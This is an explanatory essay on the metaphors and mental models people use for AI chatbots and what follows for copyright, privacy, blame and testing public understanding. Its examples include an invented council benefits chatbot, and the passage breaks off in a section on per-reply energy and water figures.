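In debates about copyright, someone who pictures an AI system as a database will see every answer as a copy of a stored text, and will want the company to credit or pay the owner each time. That rule suits a search product that can show which pages it used, but it poorly suits an answer the model composes from its weights, which may have no single source to credit. The dispute over such answers is mainly about whether the company was entitled to copy the texts for training. Someone who pictures a script will see no copyright problem, since the company's staff would have written every line. Even the accurate answer, that the system guesses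 words, can mislead people if they conclude that it never copies, because language models do sometimes reproduce passages of their training text.

The wording of opinion polls can add to the confusion. In February 2024, Pew Research Center (2024) asked Americans whether generative AI programs need to credit their sources, and 54% said yes, 14% said no and 32% were unsure. In the question, Pew said that these programs "review large amounts of information" to come up with responses, which sounds like looking things up. This wording may have led some respondents to answer with a lookup system in mind.

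A resident who pictures an AI system as a database will expect the company to find their entry and delete it. The company can do that with a saved conversation, but removing a personal detail that the model learned from its training text is much harder, because training leaves no separate record of it in the weights. A resident who pictures a script has little reason to think that their words go anywhere, and may type in a full medical history. Those who imagine a person writing the replies are wrong, but they will probably be more careful about what they share, which protects their privacy.

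Blame is the most practical of these issues for a council. If Aldwick's chatbot gives a claimant the wrong deadline, a resident who pictures a database will look for a wrong entry and expect the problem to end once someone corrects it. A resident who pictures a script will want to know who wrote the line. Both would be puzzled to learn that every document on the council's system gave the right date. A resident who knows that the model composes its answers can see that it will sometimes get a date wrong even when the documents are right, and may ask why the council let the chatbot state deadlines without a check.

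Some people would blame the AI itself. Eom and colleagues found that 65% of Americans agreed that generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions, while 41.5% agreed that such systems can only do what humans tell them to do, so at least 6.5% must have agreed with both. The wording leaves open whether some meant that the company should answer for its system. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, a smaller study of manipulative chatbot replies by Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), the 34 participants variously blamed companies and developers, the model or its users. After an Air Canada chatbot misinformed a customer, a tribunal held the airline liable and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible.

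### Four distinctions that the slogans blur

Experts hold folk theories about AI too. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026, *PNAS Nexus*) traces six common mistakes to four distinctions that people fail to make. Several of the slogans behind these mistakes come from careful, limited arguments. "Stochastic parrots", for example, comes from a 2021 paper that criticised the scale of language models, the origins of their training data and the harms of human-like synthetic text. People later used the phrase without the argument, as a complete account of what the models are.

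What an AI product can do depends on more than its model's training. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, an early system that let a language model query genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Results also depend on how people work with the model. In a 2024 trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a later trial, the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. These doctors' accuracy was 82–85%, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources.

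At each step, a language model gives every possible next fragment of text a probability, and the product's settings determine how it picks one. The text is predictable if the model always picks the most likely fragment, but many settings allow less likely ones, which is why the same question can get different answers. If a resident brings an alarming screenshot to a public meeting, it shows that the chatbot can give that answer, but not how often it does. The same is true of a salesperson's single impressive demonstration. Asking the question fifty times, in several wordings, would give the meeting a much better idea of how often the answer comes up.

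An AI product can have three kinds of memory. The model's weights hold a compressed, imperfect trace of its training text. The current conversation, including any documents the product adds, works as a short-term memory of limited size. Outside storage includes saved chats, user profiles and databases, and the product can copy selected items from it into a later conversation. Many of the privacy risks lie in this outside storage, where the company's rules about access and retention matter most.

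**Competence and agency.** Competence is what a system can reliably do. Agency, as Lin uses the term, involves beliefs, desires and intentions. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reported that 49% of American users of language models thought the models were smarter than they themselves were. That may be a fair judgement of competence for many tasks, but it does not imply that the models want anything. A system without desires can still do damage, since Aldwick's chatbot, for example, could delete the wrong record if it can edit records.

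The six misconceptions are easier to compare side by side:

| Misconception | What is true in it | Distinction it blurs | Mistake that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is just autocomplete" | Training teaches a model to predict the next fragment of text | Training and the deployed system | Dismissing what the system can do with tools |
| "It is the average of the internet" | A model learns which continuations are likely | What it could write and what it wrote | Treating bland answers as inevitable, when they often reflect the product's settings |
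| "It just memorises its training data" | Models sometimes reproduce passages word for word | The kinds of memory | Treating every answer as a copy, instead of checking where copying happens |
| "It remembers everything about me", or "it remembers nothing" | The weights stay fixed in use, but a product may store chats | The kinds of memory | Expecting it to learn from every chat, or assuming that no one keeps anything |
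| "Safety training is a filter on a neutral core" | Some products do have separate filters | Training and the deployed system | Thinking that someone can remove the safety training at no cost and find a neutral system underneath |
| "It thinks like a human", or "it understands nothing" | Models do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Competence and agency | Treating the system as a person, or dismissing what it can do |

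The Searchlight respondents who chose the database come closest to the misconception about memorised training data, because both assume that the answer already exists somewhere, word for word.

The filter misconception is the least familiar to most people, but it could matter a great deal to a public body that wants to run a free model on its own computers. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, avoids certain political topics. In the official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite some answers. Running the model elsewhere removes those filters, but the model still refuses some questions because further training built the refusals into its weights. A public body that asks only whether the model has a filter would miss these refusals. Independent groups have since retrained or edited the weights to reduce them.

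### Two slogans rewritten

"It is just autocomplete" is accurate about how a language model produces text, and it is good enough for someone who needs reminding that a smooth sentence may be false. It fails when Aldwick's council has to decide what the chatbot may do. On a phone, autocomplete offers a word and the user accepts or ignores it. A deployed system can treat the text that the model produces as an instruction, for example to search a file or send a letter, and then feed the result back to the model for the next step. A councillor who thinks of autocomplete may therefore see no need for a rule about which records the system can change. Lin's advice is to ask how the behaviour changes once the model has tools. A better sentence for the briefing paper would be:

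> "The model writes by choosing one piece of text after another, and this product can use that text to search our files or change a record."

The second half of that sentence has to describe the actual product. If Aldwick's chatbot can only search, the sentence should include that limit, because it gives the councillors less reason to worry.

"It remembers everything I say" contains a reasonable fear about saved conversations. It runs together three possibilities, though: that the model changes as the person types, that it can refer back to earlier parts of the conversation, and that the company keeps a copy. The first is false of ordinary chatbots, because the weights stay fixed. The second is true within limits, since a very long conversation may outgrow the space available for it. The third depends on the product and often on its settings. A claimant could use this sentence instead:

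> "The model does not change while I type, but the company may keep what I write, use it in later chats or train a future model on it."

This is longer and less memorable than the slogan, but it leads to questions a council can settle in a contract, such as how long the company keeps the conversations, who can read them and whether it may use them for training.

### Where Lin's account is open to dispute

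Lin's strongest claims are about memory and deployment, which anyone with access to a product's design can check. The claims about understanding are much more open to dispute. Lin states flatly that language models lack human-like understanding, unified beliefs or intentions, and consciousness, citing one of Lin's own earlier papers. Yet Lin acknowledges in the conclusion that the framework does not settle whether the models genuinely understand, reason or have agency, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement. If the question is open, then "it understands nothing" and "it thinks like a human" are both disputed claims, and Lin takes a side by calling them misconceptions.

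Lin's argument depends on separating functional understanding, which is using information appropriately across many tasks, from the embodied, experienced understanding that people have. Lin says that current models have no body, do not keep learning during use and lack a stable internal state. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires any of these things, even if Lin is right that models lack them. Someone who thinks understanding is the ability to use information well would say that Lin has already granted it to the models. Lin also calls debates about AI rights premature, which is a judgement about priorities that no description of the technology can establish.

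For most local decisions, a briefing can avoid the dispute. Both sides could accept the statement "It answers most questions about housing rules correctly, and the council is responsible when it does not", provided someone has measured its accuracy. But a jury on companion chatbots, or on the moral status of AI, would need to hear the disagreement.

Lin can also be too strict with simplifications. The American Psychological Association tells authors that the organisation running a generative AI system will probably have access to whatever they enter, and Lin objects that this lumps together products with different storage rules. That objection matters to a university choosing between products, but the warning is good enough for an author about to paste a confidential manuscript into an ordinary chatbot, because a fuller account would usually lead to the same decision. Lin's paper is also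 conceptual and has no data of its own, so it gives no evidence that people who learn the four distinctions make better judgements.

### What a five-minute video can change

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested whether the way someone presents a language model changes what people believe about it. In November 2024 they recruited 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI and assigned them at random to one of four groups. Three groups watched a video of less than five minutes, and the fourth watched nothing. The videos shared most of their introduction, a section on learning from data, and the same narrator, but each had a different main section:

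- The machine video explained how a model predicts the next word.
- The tool video covered useful tasks and how to word a request.
- The companion video presented the models as social partners, and compared talking to one to talking to a close friend who truly cares.

Everyone then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. The companion group's average rating was 2.76, compared with 2.40 for the other three groups together. Its average was 5.00 compared with 4.47 for cognitive capacities such as reasoning, and 2.15 compared with 1.62 for emotional capacities. The video made no detectable difference to ratings of physical capacities such as tiredness, which everyone rated close to the bottom of the scale.

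These shifts are modest, and even the companion group mostly doubted that the models have emotions. The companion video also went beyond metaphor and included the claim that the models are "social and intelligent beings", so some viewers may simply have believed what they heard. But the difference remained when Chen and colleagues excluded the five capacities mentioned in the video, which shows that viewers had also drawn further conclusions of their own.

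People who watched the machine or tool video rated language models' mental capacities no lower than people who watched no video. This may be because participants already rated most capacities low, or because the machine video used words like "learn" and "pay attention", though it is unclear from the study whether the wording mattered. Both groups were more confident than the no-video group that they could get a model to do what they wanted. The tool group also trusted the models' output more than the companion group did (4.77 against 4.31), so making a system sound more human did not make people trust its answers more. People who watched any of the videos were more confident in their ratings of mental capacities than those who watched none. An organiser who shows jurors a short film should therefore expect them to feel surer of their views, whether or not those views are correct.

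Nine months later the team repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and 10 of the 40 capacities, and the companion video had much the same effect. This time participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an invented AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, including some of the right answers and some of the wrong ones. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and which video they had watched made no significant difference overall.

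The exception was self-contradictory answers. Across all groups, agreement with Theta fell from 85% when its answer was consistent to 62% when it was not. In the machine group, it fell from 87% to 57%. A short account of how a model produces text may therefore make people more likely to notice when an answer contradicts itself. But this is one result from a low-stakes quiz given right after the video, and the experiment included no questions about laws, contracts or blame, so it is a weak basis for predicting how a citizens' jury would vote.

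### The case for metaphors and the case against them

Metaphors convey ideas quickly. A councillor who hears "Treat it like a new intern" can see at once that someone must check the work, and another councillor can reply that nobody lets an intern approve a benefit claim. Lin's four distinctions take a page to explain, and few people could recall all of them in the middle of an argument. A good metaphor can also support correct reasoning, as the water and crowd analogies did for people working out electrical circuits.

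Banning metaphors would not work, because people come up with their own. Chen and colleagues cite surveys in which people compared AI to things as different as tools and genies. Lin cites nationally representative studies by Cheng and colleagues (2026), which found that the public's metaphors affect trust in AI and its adoption, and that people increasingly see AI as human-like.

Metaphors lead people to assume things nobody has argued for. An intern learns from correction, so a council that thinks of its chatbot as an intern might pay for close supervision in the first month and then reduce it. But the model will be no better in the second month unless someone has changed the product. Calling the system a "tool" suggests that any harm is the user's fault. This favors the company that made the system, even though its training choices also affect the answers. People who object to "intern"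 as too human often choose "tool" without noticing this bias.

Human-like wording can have these effects even when nobody has chosen a metaphor. Lin cites research showing that such wording has become more common in computer scientists' papers and that news coverage then amplifies it. Lin also cites a study that found personification in UNESCO's guidance on generative AI. Shi and colleagues summarise experiments in which human-like voices or the use of "I" made a system seem more accurate and less risky, although the quality of its information had not changed. A council's chatbot could easily avoid this by writing "The deadline on the council's website is 4 May", with a link to the page, instead of "I believe your deadline is 4 May".

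### Stating where a metaphor fails

An obvious compromise is to keep the metaphor and state its limits beside it. For Aldwick's chatbot, assuming that it can search files and change records, the pairs might look like this:

| Metaphor | Useful point | Unargued conclusion | Limit to state beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Fluent text may be false | It can only write | "It can also search our files and change a record." |
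| Search engine | Answers may draw on real documents | Every answer has a source that supports it | "It may write something that the documents do not say." |
| New intern | Someone must check its work | It learns from correction and shares the blame | "Correcting it does not retrain it, and the council answers for its mistakes." |
| Tool | People decide whether to use it | Only the user can be at fault | "The company's training and the council's instructions also affect its answers." |

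Each limit rules out a specific wrong conclusion, so it is more useful than a general warning that no metaphor is perfect. For example, a resident who has read the intern row has a reason to ask who will still be checking answers in a year.

The compromise has weaknesses. Chen and colleagues' participants drew conclusions about capacities that the companion video never mentioned, so a caveat about one conclusion may leave several others uncorrected. The caveat needed also depends on the decision. The one about retraining helps a councillor who is planning supervision, but it doesn't help a claimant who might expect the system to keep a confidence as an intern would, when the company in fact keeps a log. The metaphor is also easier to repeat than its caveat. The phrase "stochastic parrots", for example, spread far beyond the argument that had given it a limited meaning.

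One remedy is to build the limit into the metaphor, so that people cannot easily repeat one without the other. "An intern who never learns on the job" is almost as short as "a new intern", and it rules out the most serious mistake, which is expecting the chatbot to learn from corrections. It would need changing for a product that stores corrections and uses them later. When a vote depends on something the metaphor gets wrong, a plain sentence about the product is safer. Aldwick's councillors can call the chatbot an intern when they discuss how carefully to check its letters, but a motion on who compensates a claimant for a missed deadline should name the council or the company.

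## Testing whether someone's understanding is accurate

Suppose Aldwick's council has written its briefing on the benefits chatbot and wants to know whether residents who read it have an accurate picture of the system. The council can't rely on asking them whether they understand it, because people often say yes when they do not.

### Why "do you understand?" fails

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil used the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's tendency to believe they understand how things work in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original method. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items such as zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four items, answered a question that required knowing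 the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

One likely cause of people overestimating their understanding is that those who can name the parts of a thing assume they know how the parts work together. Another is that a complete explanation has no obvious end point, so people can't easily tell when theirs is incomplete, whereas someone who has forgotten the name of a capital city knows it at once. Both causes apply to AI, since a resident who has heard of algorithms, training data and neural networks can name the parts but has no easy way to notice what is missing.

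The question of whether someone understands a system is also ambiguous. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Similarly, a resident who uses a chatbot every day may say they understand it and mean that they know how to use it. This may help explain the gap between daily users' confidence and their scores in the Rutgers-led survey.

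People rate their understanding of a system lower after trying to explain it, but the lower ratings aren't necessarily more accurate. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining something unrelated also lowers the ratings. So a resident who gives themselves a lower mark after explaining a chatbot may only have become more cautious in general, without finding a specific gap in their understanding.

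### The illusion with explanations of AI

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people who mostly had no practical knowledge of AI. Forty took part in a video call with a researcher, and 107 took part online. They played private lenders on an invented platform, where an AI system predicted each borrower's risk of default. The explanation was a table of loan requests. Red shading marked details that had raised the predicted risk, and blue shading marked details that had lowered it. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages:

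| Stage | Online group | Video-call group |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | Not asked |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing their own explanation | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After taking a test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The test had eight questions about what the system would predict. The online group averaged 2.66 correct answers and the video-call group 2.85, while guessing would give 1.86. The online group finished less confident than it had been before seeing any explanation. Only the video-call group's ratings clearly fell after writing an explanation. That group spent about 11 minutes on the exercise, compared with about 7 online, so it may need some effort to work.

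People felt they understood more than they could use. Everyone saw the explanations before taking the test, so the experiment cannot show whether the shading improved their predictions.

Jurors who prepare by questioning a chatbot may also overestimate how well they understand a topic. *Overconfidence without Understanding* reports an experiment with 102 university students in which a chatbot's explanations increased the illusion of understanding. The topics were general and did not include AI.

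### Four outcomes that can move apart

An organiser who says that a briefing "worked" could mean any of four things:

- **Felt understanding** is a person's sense that they know how the system works.
- **Trust** is their willingness to rely on it.
- **Recall** is their ability to repeat what the briefing said.
- **Accurate understanding** is their ability to work out correctly what the system will do or what would follow from using it.

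The lenders in Chromik and colleagues' study felt they understood more but still got most predictions wrong. Performance can also improve without a significant change in reported trust. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave some participants short descriptions of how an AI system typically behaved. The descriptions improved performance in two tasks, labelling reviews and birds, but made no significant difference to how much people said they trusted the system, so a trust rating alone would not have shown the benefit.

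*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that extra explanatory material may make a system feel more trustworthy without improving understanding or performance. An accurate explanation of a bad system should lower trust.

Recall is the easiest of the four to test, but it can be a misleading measure of understanding. A juror may remember that the Austrian job-seeker score used "logistic regression" and still think that age doesn't affect the score. Another may know that the formula repeats patterns from old records but have forgotten the term.

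### Five ways to measure accurate understanding

The measures below use Aldwick's chatbot, which answers questions about benefits by searching the council's documents.

| Measure | Example | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction test | "The rule changed yesterday, but the council's documents still give the old one. What will the chatbot probably say?" | Share of new cases right, compared with guessing |
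| "What if" question | "Would tomorrow's answers change if the council corrected the document? What if a claimant corrected the chatbot instead?" | One point for each change judged correctly, including changes that have no effect |
| Explaining back | "Tell a neighbour why the chatbot sometimes gives a wrong deadline." | Two people mark each answer separately against a list of points |
| Drawing | "Draw what happens between a question and its answer." | Correct, missing and wrong arrows, compared with the expert model |
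| Policy choice | "The council can pay for 1,200 checks of the chatbot's answers. Should it do them all in the first month or 100 a month for a year?" | Difference between groups that read different facts |

A prediction test checks whether people can use their mental model to predict the system's output for a case they have not seen. Chromik and colleagues asked people to predict a risk band, such as 0–20%, so they could also measure how far off each wrong answer was. They asked how confident people were in each prediction, which shows whether someone knows when they are guessing. The test does not show the reasons behind an answer. It also requires someone to run the real system on the test cases, so a council may need to include that access in its contract.

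"What if" questions are a better test of whether someone understands causes, because they change only one thing at a time. They should include changes that make no difference, or a person who thinks everything matters will score well. They work less well when causes combine. Some of Chromik and colleagues' participants noticed that self-employed borrowers in rural areas were rated high risk, but missed that another detail, such as gender, also played a part. Questions that change one detail at a time would not reveal that mistake.

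Asking people to explain the system in their own words can uncover misconceptions that test writers didn't think of. But it underrates people who understand more than they can put into words, and overrates those who repeat phrases from the briefing. Vague answers, such as "It looks at your age, your history and that kind of thing", are a particular problem because they are hard to mark wrong. The marker should ask which way each factor pushes the result and how the factors combine.

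A person's drawing of an AI system shows where they think things happen. One resident may draw an official reading every answer before it goes out, and another may leave out the company's stored copy of the conversation. Drawings reveal little about how often people think something happens or how large they think an effect is, and an arrow can mean many different things until the person who drew it explains it. Asking a few minutes of questions about the drawing is therefore more useful than scoring it precisely.

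Asking participants to make a policy choice comes closest to what a jury will do, but their choices depend on values as well as facts. Someone might know that the chatbot does not learn from corrections and still want all the checks in the first month, so that staff can find faults early and rewrite its instructions. Marking that person wrong would be unfair. A better method is to tell half the participants that the product stores corrections and reuses them, tell the other half that it does not, and compare their choices. If both halves choose alike, they may not have used the fact in deciding, or they may not think it matters. The organiser should tell everyone the truth afterwards.

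A decision task with no right answer to score people against can still show what they want to know. In one such task, described in *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) asked 24 people, recruited through a job agency and a housing complex for mostly retired residents, to decide whether to adopt an employment algorithm or a health wristband. Participants could question a researcher first. Their confidence rose after the answers, but they had trouble judging their own understanding. Those who saw high risks asked about the intentions behind the system, while those who saw low risks asked how it operated.

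### What people learn from watching an algorithm

In the most detailed prediction test so far, Popowski and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,250 people and 25 feed-ranking algorithms. They tested a theory that people can predict what an algorithm will do if and only if it meets three conditions. The concept it uses must be familiar enough to come to mind ("available") and form a single idea ("compact"), and the algorithm must apply that concept much as a person would ("aligned").

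Five of the algorithms met all three conditions. They ranked posts by likes, recency, severe toxicity, factual presentation or writing quality. The other 20 each failed at least one condition. One ranked posts by their proportion of commas, a concept few people would think of. Another put well-written or badly written posts first depending on how many likes they had, which is hard to hold as one idea. A third ranked posts by how caring they were, but its model often rated this inaccurately.

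Each participant studied a feed from one algorithm for at least a minute. They practised on ten pairs of new posts and learned after each whether they had put the right post first. They then ordered 30 test pairs without feedback. Each pair combined a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth. Finally, participants described in their own words what they thought the algorithm did, and two researchers rated from 0 to 3 how well each description matched the real rule.

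Average accuracy was 85% on the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% on the rest. Guessing would give 50%. Even the hardest of the five had higher accuracy (79.6%) than the easiest of the others (61.6%). No single condition or pair of conditions made a statistically detectable difference without the rest.

These results support the theory a little less strongly than they seem to, because the third condition is close to what the test measures. If an algorithm applies "caring" differently from the participant, the participant will get pairs wrong almost by definition. Popowski and colleagues also decided in advance which algorithms met which conditions, and they acknowledge that real algorithms lie on a spectrum.

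The written descriptions matter just as much for designing a test. Popowski and colleagues report that 61% of people in the favourable conditions held a largely or completely correct model, compared with under 1% in the other conditions. The 61% looks too high, because they count 125 such people across five algorithms with about 50 participants each, which would be about half. People with a completely correct model predicted 97.5% of pairs correctly, so finding the rule was much harder than applying it. But 8% of all participants scored 80% or more with a model that had little or nothing to do with the real rule.

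### How a wrong model can pass the test

Those 8% were mostly using a pattern that happened to correlate with the real rule. One participant scored 87% by putting the shorter post first, although the algorithm combined likes, retweets and views. Two others scored nearly perfectly on an algorithm that counted words like "I" and "me", because they had noticed that posts 15 to 17 days old ranked lower.

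Writing quality shows how to design a test that catches this. In the study's posts, ranking by writing quality and ranking the least toxic posts first gave the same order for 85% of pairs. Suppose one person knows that the algorithm rewards good writing, and another believes it rewards politeness. If both apply their rule without slips, their scores on two different tests would be:

| Test | Good writing (correct) | Politeness (wrong) | Guessing |
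|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ordinary pairs | 20 | 17 | 10 |
| 20 chosen pairs, 10 of which separate the two rules | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Those 10 separating pairs on their own | 10 | 0 | 5 |

On ordinary pairs of posts, someone who wrongly believes the algorithm favors politeness scores 85% and appears to understand it. A pair that exposes the mistake might put a well-argued post full of insults beside a friendly post in broken sentences. This person will get every such pair wrong, while someone who is guessing will get about half of them right.

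In an earlier version of their study, Popowski and colleagues found that people did better than expected on an algorithm that divided likes by views. Rival mental models could also explain this result, so the team reran the test with posts that lacked the correlations that had happened to help people, and accuracy fell.

A council can find the likely rival explanations of how a system works in its interviews with residents. If some residents think the Austrian score marks people down for their age and others think it marks them down for gaps in their work history, the test needs to include an older applicant with an unbroken record and a younger one with long gaps. No test can rule out every rival explanation, so it helps to add one question asking people to explain their choice.

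### What the ranking experiment leaves open

Popowski and colleagues' participants learned from examples, without any explanation of the algorithm. One sentence of explanation could have completely changed some results. The comma algorithm was baffling only because nobody thinks of commas, and anyone who was told the rule could apply it by counting. An explanation would help less with a rule that combines several unrelated ideas, and it could not help anyone predict the random swaps that the researchers added to some rankings. The 54% figure therefore describes how well people do from examples alone, and they might do much better on some systems after a good briefing.

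The task was also narrow. It used only political posts and no personalised feeds, and comparing the top of a ranking with the bottom is easier than comparing adjacent items. Popowski and colleagues add that people may need to know about a system's internals to predict its errors, even if they can predict its ordinary behaviour without that knowledge. Errors often matter most for a public decision.

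### Judging a system from a few answers

Residents at a public meeting may see a chatbot answer three or four questions and then have to predict how it would handle thousands more. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of this kind of reasoning across 79 tasks. People estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate.

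For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. A statistical model trained on the responses estimated a 46% chance that people would change their minds after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

Generalising in this way can make a more capable system worse to use. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. Suppose there are ten questions of each kind. A user who sees the first model's limits asks it only the arithmetic questions and gets ten right answers. A user who assumes the second model can do all mathematics asks it all thirty questions and gets ten wrong answers.

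Vafa and colleagues concluded that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences. The evidence for this is weak. In their strictest setting, where a person would use a model only if 99% sure of it, GPT-4 scored lowest of eight models, but all eight scored between 0.379 and 0.392. The team also estimated people's beliefs with a statistical model. The language models they tested are now several generations old, so the rankings are less likely to still hold than the findings about how people reason.

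People tend to assume that whatever is hard for them is hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that when a system fails at a task humans find easy, people take the failure as strong evidence that the system is bad overall, which can lead them to reject a useful one. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people also expect an AI system's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not.

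Later experiments complicate this. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated a system that looked for people in images. They gave it about 95 when it found everyone and around 70 when it missed people who were barely visible. The difficulty of the case affected ratings somewhat, but participants still marked the system down heavily for mistakes a human might also make.

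*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) tested the idea more directly. Its 577 participants saw an AI system make errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its attempts to draw diagrams, on either easier or harder tasks. As expected, more errors made people less willing to use the system. But errors on easy tasks did not reduce their willingness significantly more than errors on hard ones, which conflicts with what Dreyfuss and Raux would predict. However, the experiment covered one kind of task and measured willingness to use the system, which may not match people's beliefs exactly.

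What people hear before a demonstration can also affect how they judge the system. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 people worked on three tasks with a chatbot after reading a page that overstated, understated or accurately described its abilities. Their ratings reflected the description more than the chatbot's performance. An organiser could therefore ask the supplier to leave out the sales pitch, and let residents choose some of the questions, including several on which the system is known to fail.

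### When no short explanation will do

Some systems may remain unpredictable however well someone explains them. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a dilemma for complex models, in which a faithful explanation overloads people and a simple one leaves out too much or misdescribes how the model reached its decision. Popowski and colleagues' results suggest that this is too pessimistic for some systems. People who know that a system "puts well-written posts first" can predict the order, even though that description omits everything about the language model doing the ranking. The dilemma remains when no simple description lets people predict what a system will do, as with a chatbot that may answer the same question differently each time.

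The public can still learn three useful things about such a system: what it typically does, how widely its behaviour varies, and who is answerable when it goes wrong. The work by Cabrera and colleagues gives some support to describing typical behaviour, since their descriptions improved performance without explaining the internals. For Aldwick's chatbot, the briefing might say this, with invented figures:

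> "In our tests, the chatbot gave the right deadline 46 times out of 50. Two of the wrong answers were off by a day, and the other two gave last year's date. Other mistakes are possible. The council will put right any loss, and claimants can appeal to the benefits office."

The prediction test also has to change, because it would be unfair to ask people what the chatbot will say to a particular claimant when nobody knows. The council can ask them roughly how many of the next 50 answers will be wrong, whether the chatbot could make a worse mistake than giving last year's date, and where a claimant should complain. It can score the estimate by how far it is from the test result, and the other two answers as right or wrong.

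This leaves residents dependent on whoever ran the tests. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) is not very worried about such dependence, since scientists also have gaps in their understanding and science still succeeds. But relying on others works only if someone has checked. If Aldwick's council has never tested the chatbot, it cannot describe how the chatbot typically behaves or the range of mistakes it makes, and residents have good reason to ask for tests before they decide.

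## Explaining energy and water use

Energy and water use can be measured with a meter, so they should be easier to explain than a chatbot's behaviour. But published figures for the water used to produce one chatbot reply range from 0.26 millilitres (mL), about five drops, to 519 mL, a little more than a standard bottle. Part of that range comes from mistakes, part from real differences between AI models, and much of the rest from differences in what each figure includes, known as its system boundary.

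### Power, energy and two ways of using water

Power is the rate at which something uses energy, so the energy used is power multiplied by time. A 100-watt television uses 100 watt-hours (Wh) in an hour and 50 Wh in half an hour. A thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on most household electricity bills.

Developers usually describe a data centre by its power. At full power, Stark Power's 300-megawatt campus in Mandan would use 300 megawatt-hours of energy every hour, or about 2.6 million in a year. Power determines how big the lines and substations have to be, while energy determines how much fuel the power stations burn. A resident who hears that a site "uses 300 megawatts a year" can't tell whether the speaker meant power or energy.

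"Using" water is ambiguous too, because it can mean withdrawal or consumption. Withdrawal is the water that someone takes from a river, a lake or the ground, even if most of it goes back. Consumption is the part that does not go back, usually because it evaporates. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) report in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* that American power stations withdraw an average of 43.8 litres for each kWh they generate but consume only 3.1 litres. Someone who writes "use" for both can therefore make a figure about fourteen times larger by reporting withdrawal instead of consumption.

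Li and colleagues project that AI worldwide will withdraw 4.2–6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027, about half of what the United Kingdom withdraws in a year. They expect it to consume 0.38–0.60 billion cubic metres. The comparison with the UK is fair because both figures are withdrawals, but a reader who thinks all the withdrawn water is used up will overestimate consumption by a factor of eleven.

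Councils also need a term for the water that a site takes in, for example from the town's mains, which *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) calls its input. A waterworks has to supply the whole input when the site draws it, even if a fifth later runs into the sewers.

### From one question to a figure

Google's paper *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the energy its Gemini assistant used for the median text prompt (a user's question or instruction) in May 2025. The last row of this table adds an estimate, not from Google, of the water that power stations would consume at the US average rate.

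| Step | Adds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 Wh | 0.14 Wh |
| Ordinary processors and memory in the same computers | 0.06 Wh | 0.20 Wh |
| Machines that stand idle, ready for busy periods | 0.02 Wh | 0.22 Wh |
| Data centre overhead, such as cooling and power conversion | 0.02 Wh | 0.24 Wh |
| Cooling water on site | 0.26 mL | 0.26 mL |
| Water consumed at power stations | about 0.75 mL | about 1 mL |

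Elsworth and colleagues also calculated that they would have reported 0.10 Wh for the same product in the same month if they had counted only the AI chips in Google's most efficient data centres.

To get from energy to water, Li and colleagues use this formula:

> water consumed = energy × on-site litres per kWh + energy × overhead factor × off-site litres per kWh

"Energy" here means the electricity the computers use. The overhead factor, which engineers call power usage effectiveness, is the data centre's total electricity use divided by the amount the computers use. It appears only in the second half because power stations supply the cooling equipment as well as the computers, while the on-site figure is already per kWh of computer energy.

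For an average Microsoft data centre in the United States, the paper gives 0.55 litres per kWh on site, an overhead factor of 1.17 and 3.142 litres per kWh at power stations. Each kWh therefore consumes 0.55 + (1.17 × 3.142) = 4.23 litres. The result for a single reply then depends on how much energy it takes:

| Energy per reply | On site | At power stations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Wh, the paper's assumption for GPT-3 | 2.2 mL | 14.7 mL | 16.9 mL |
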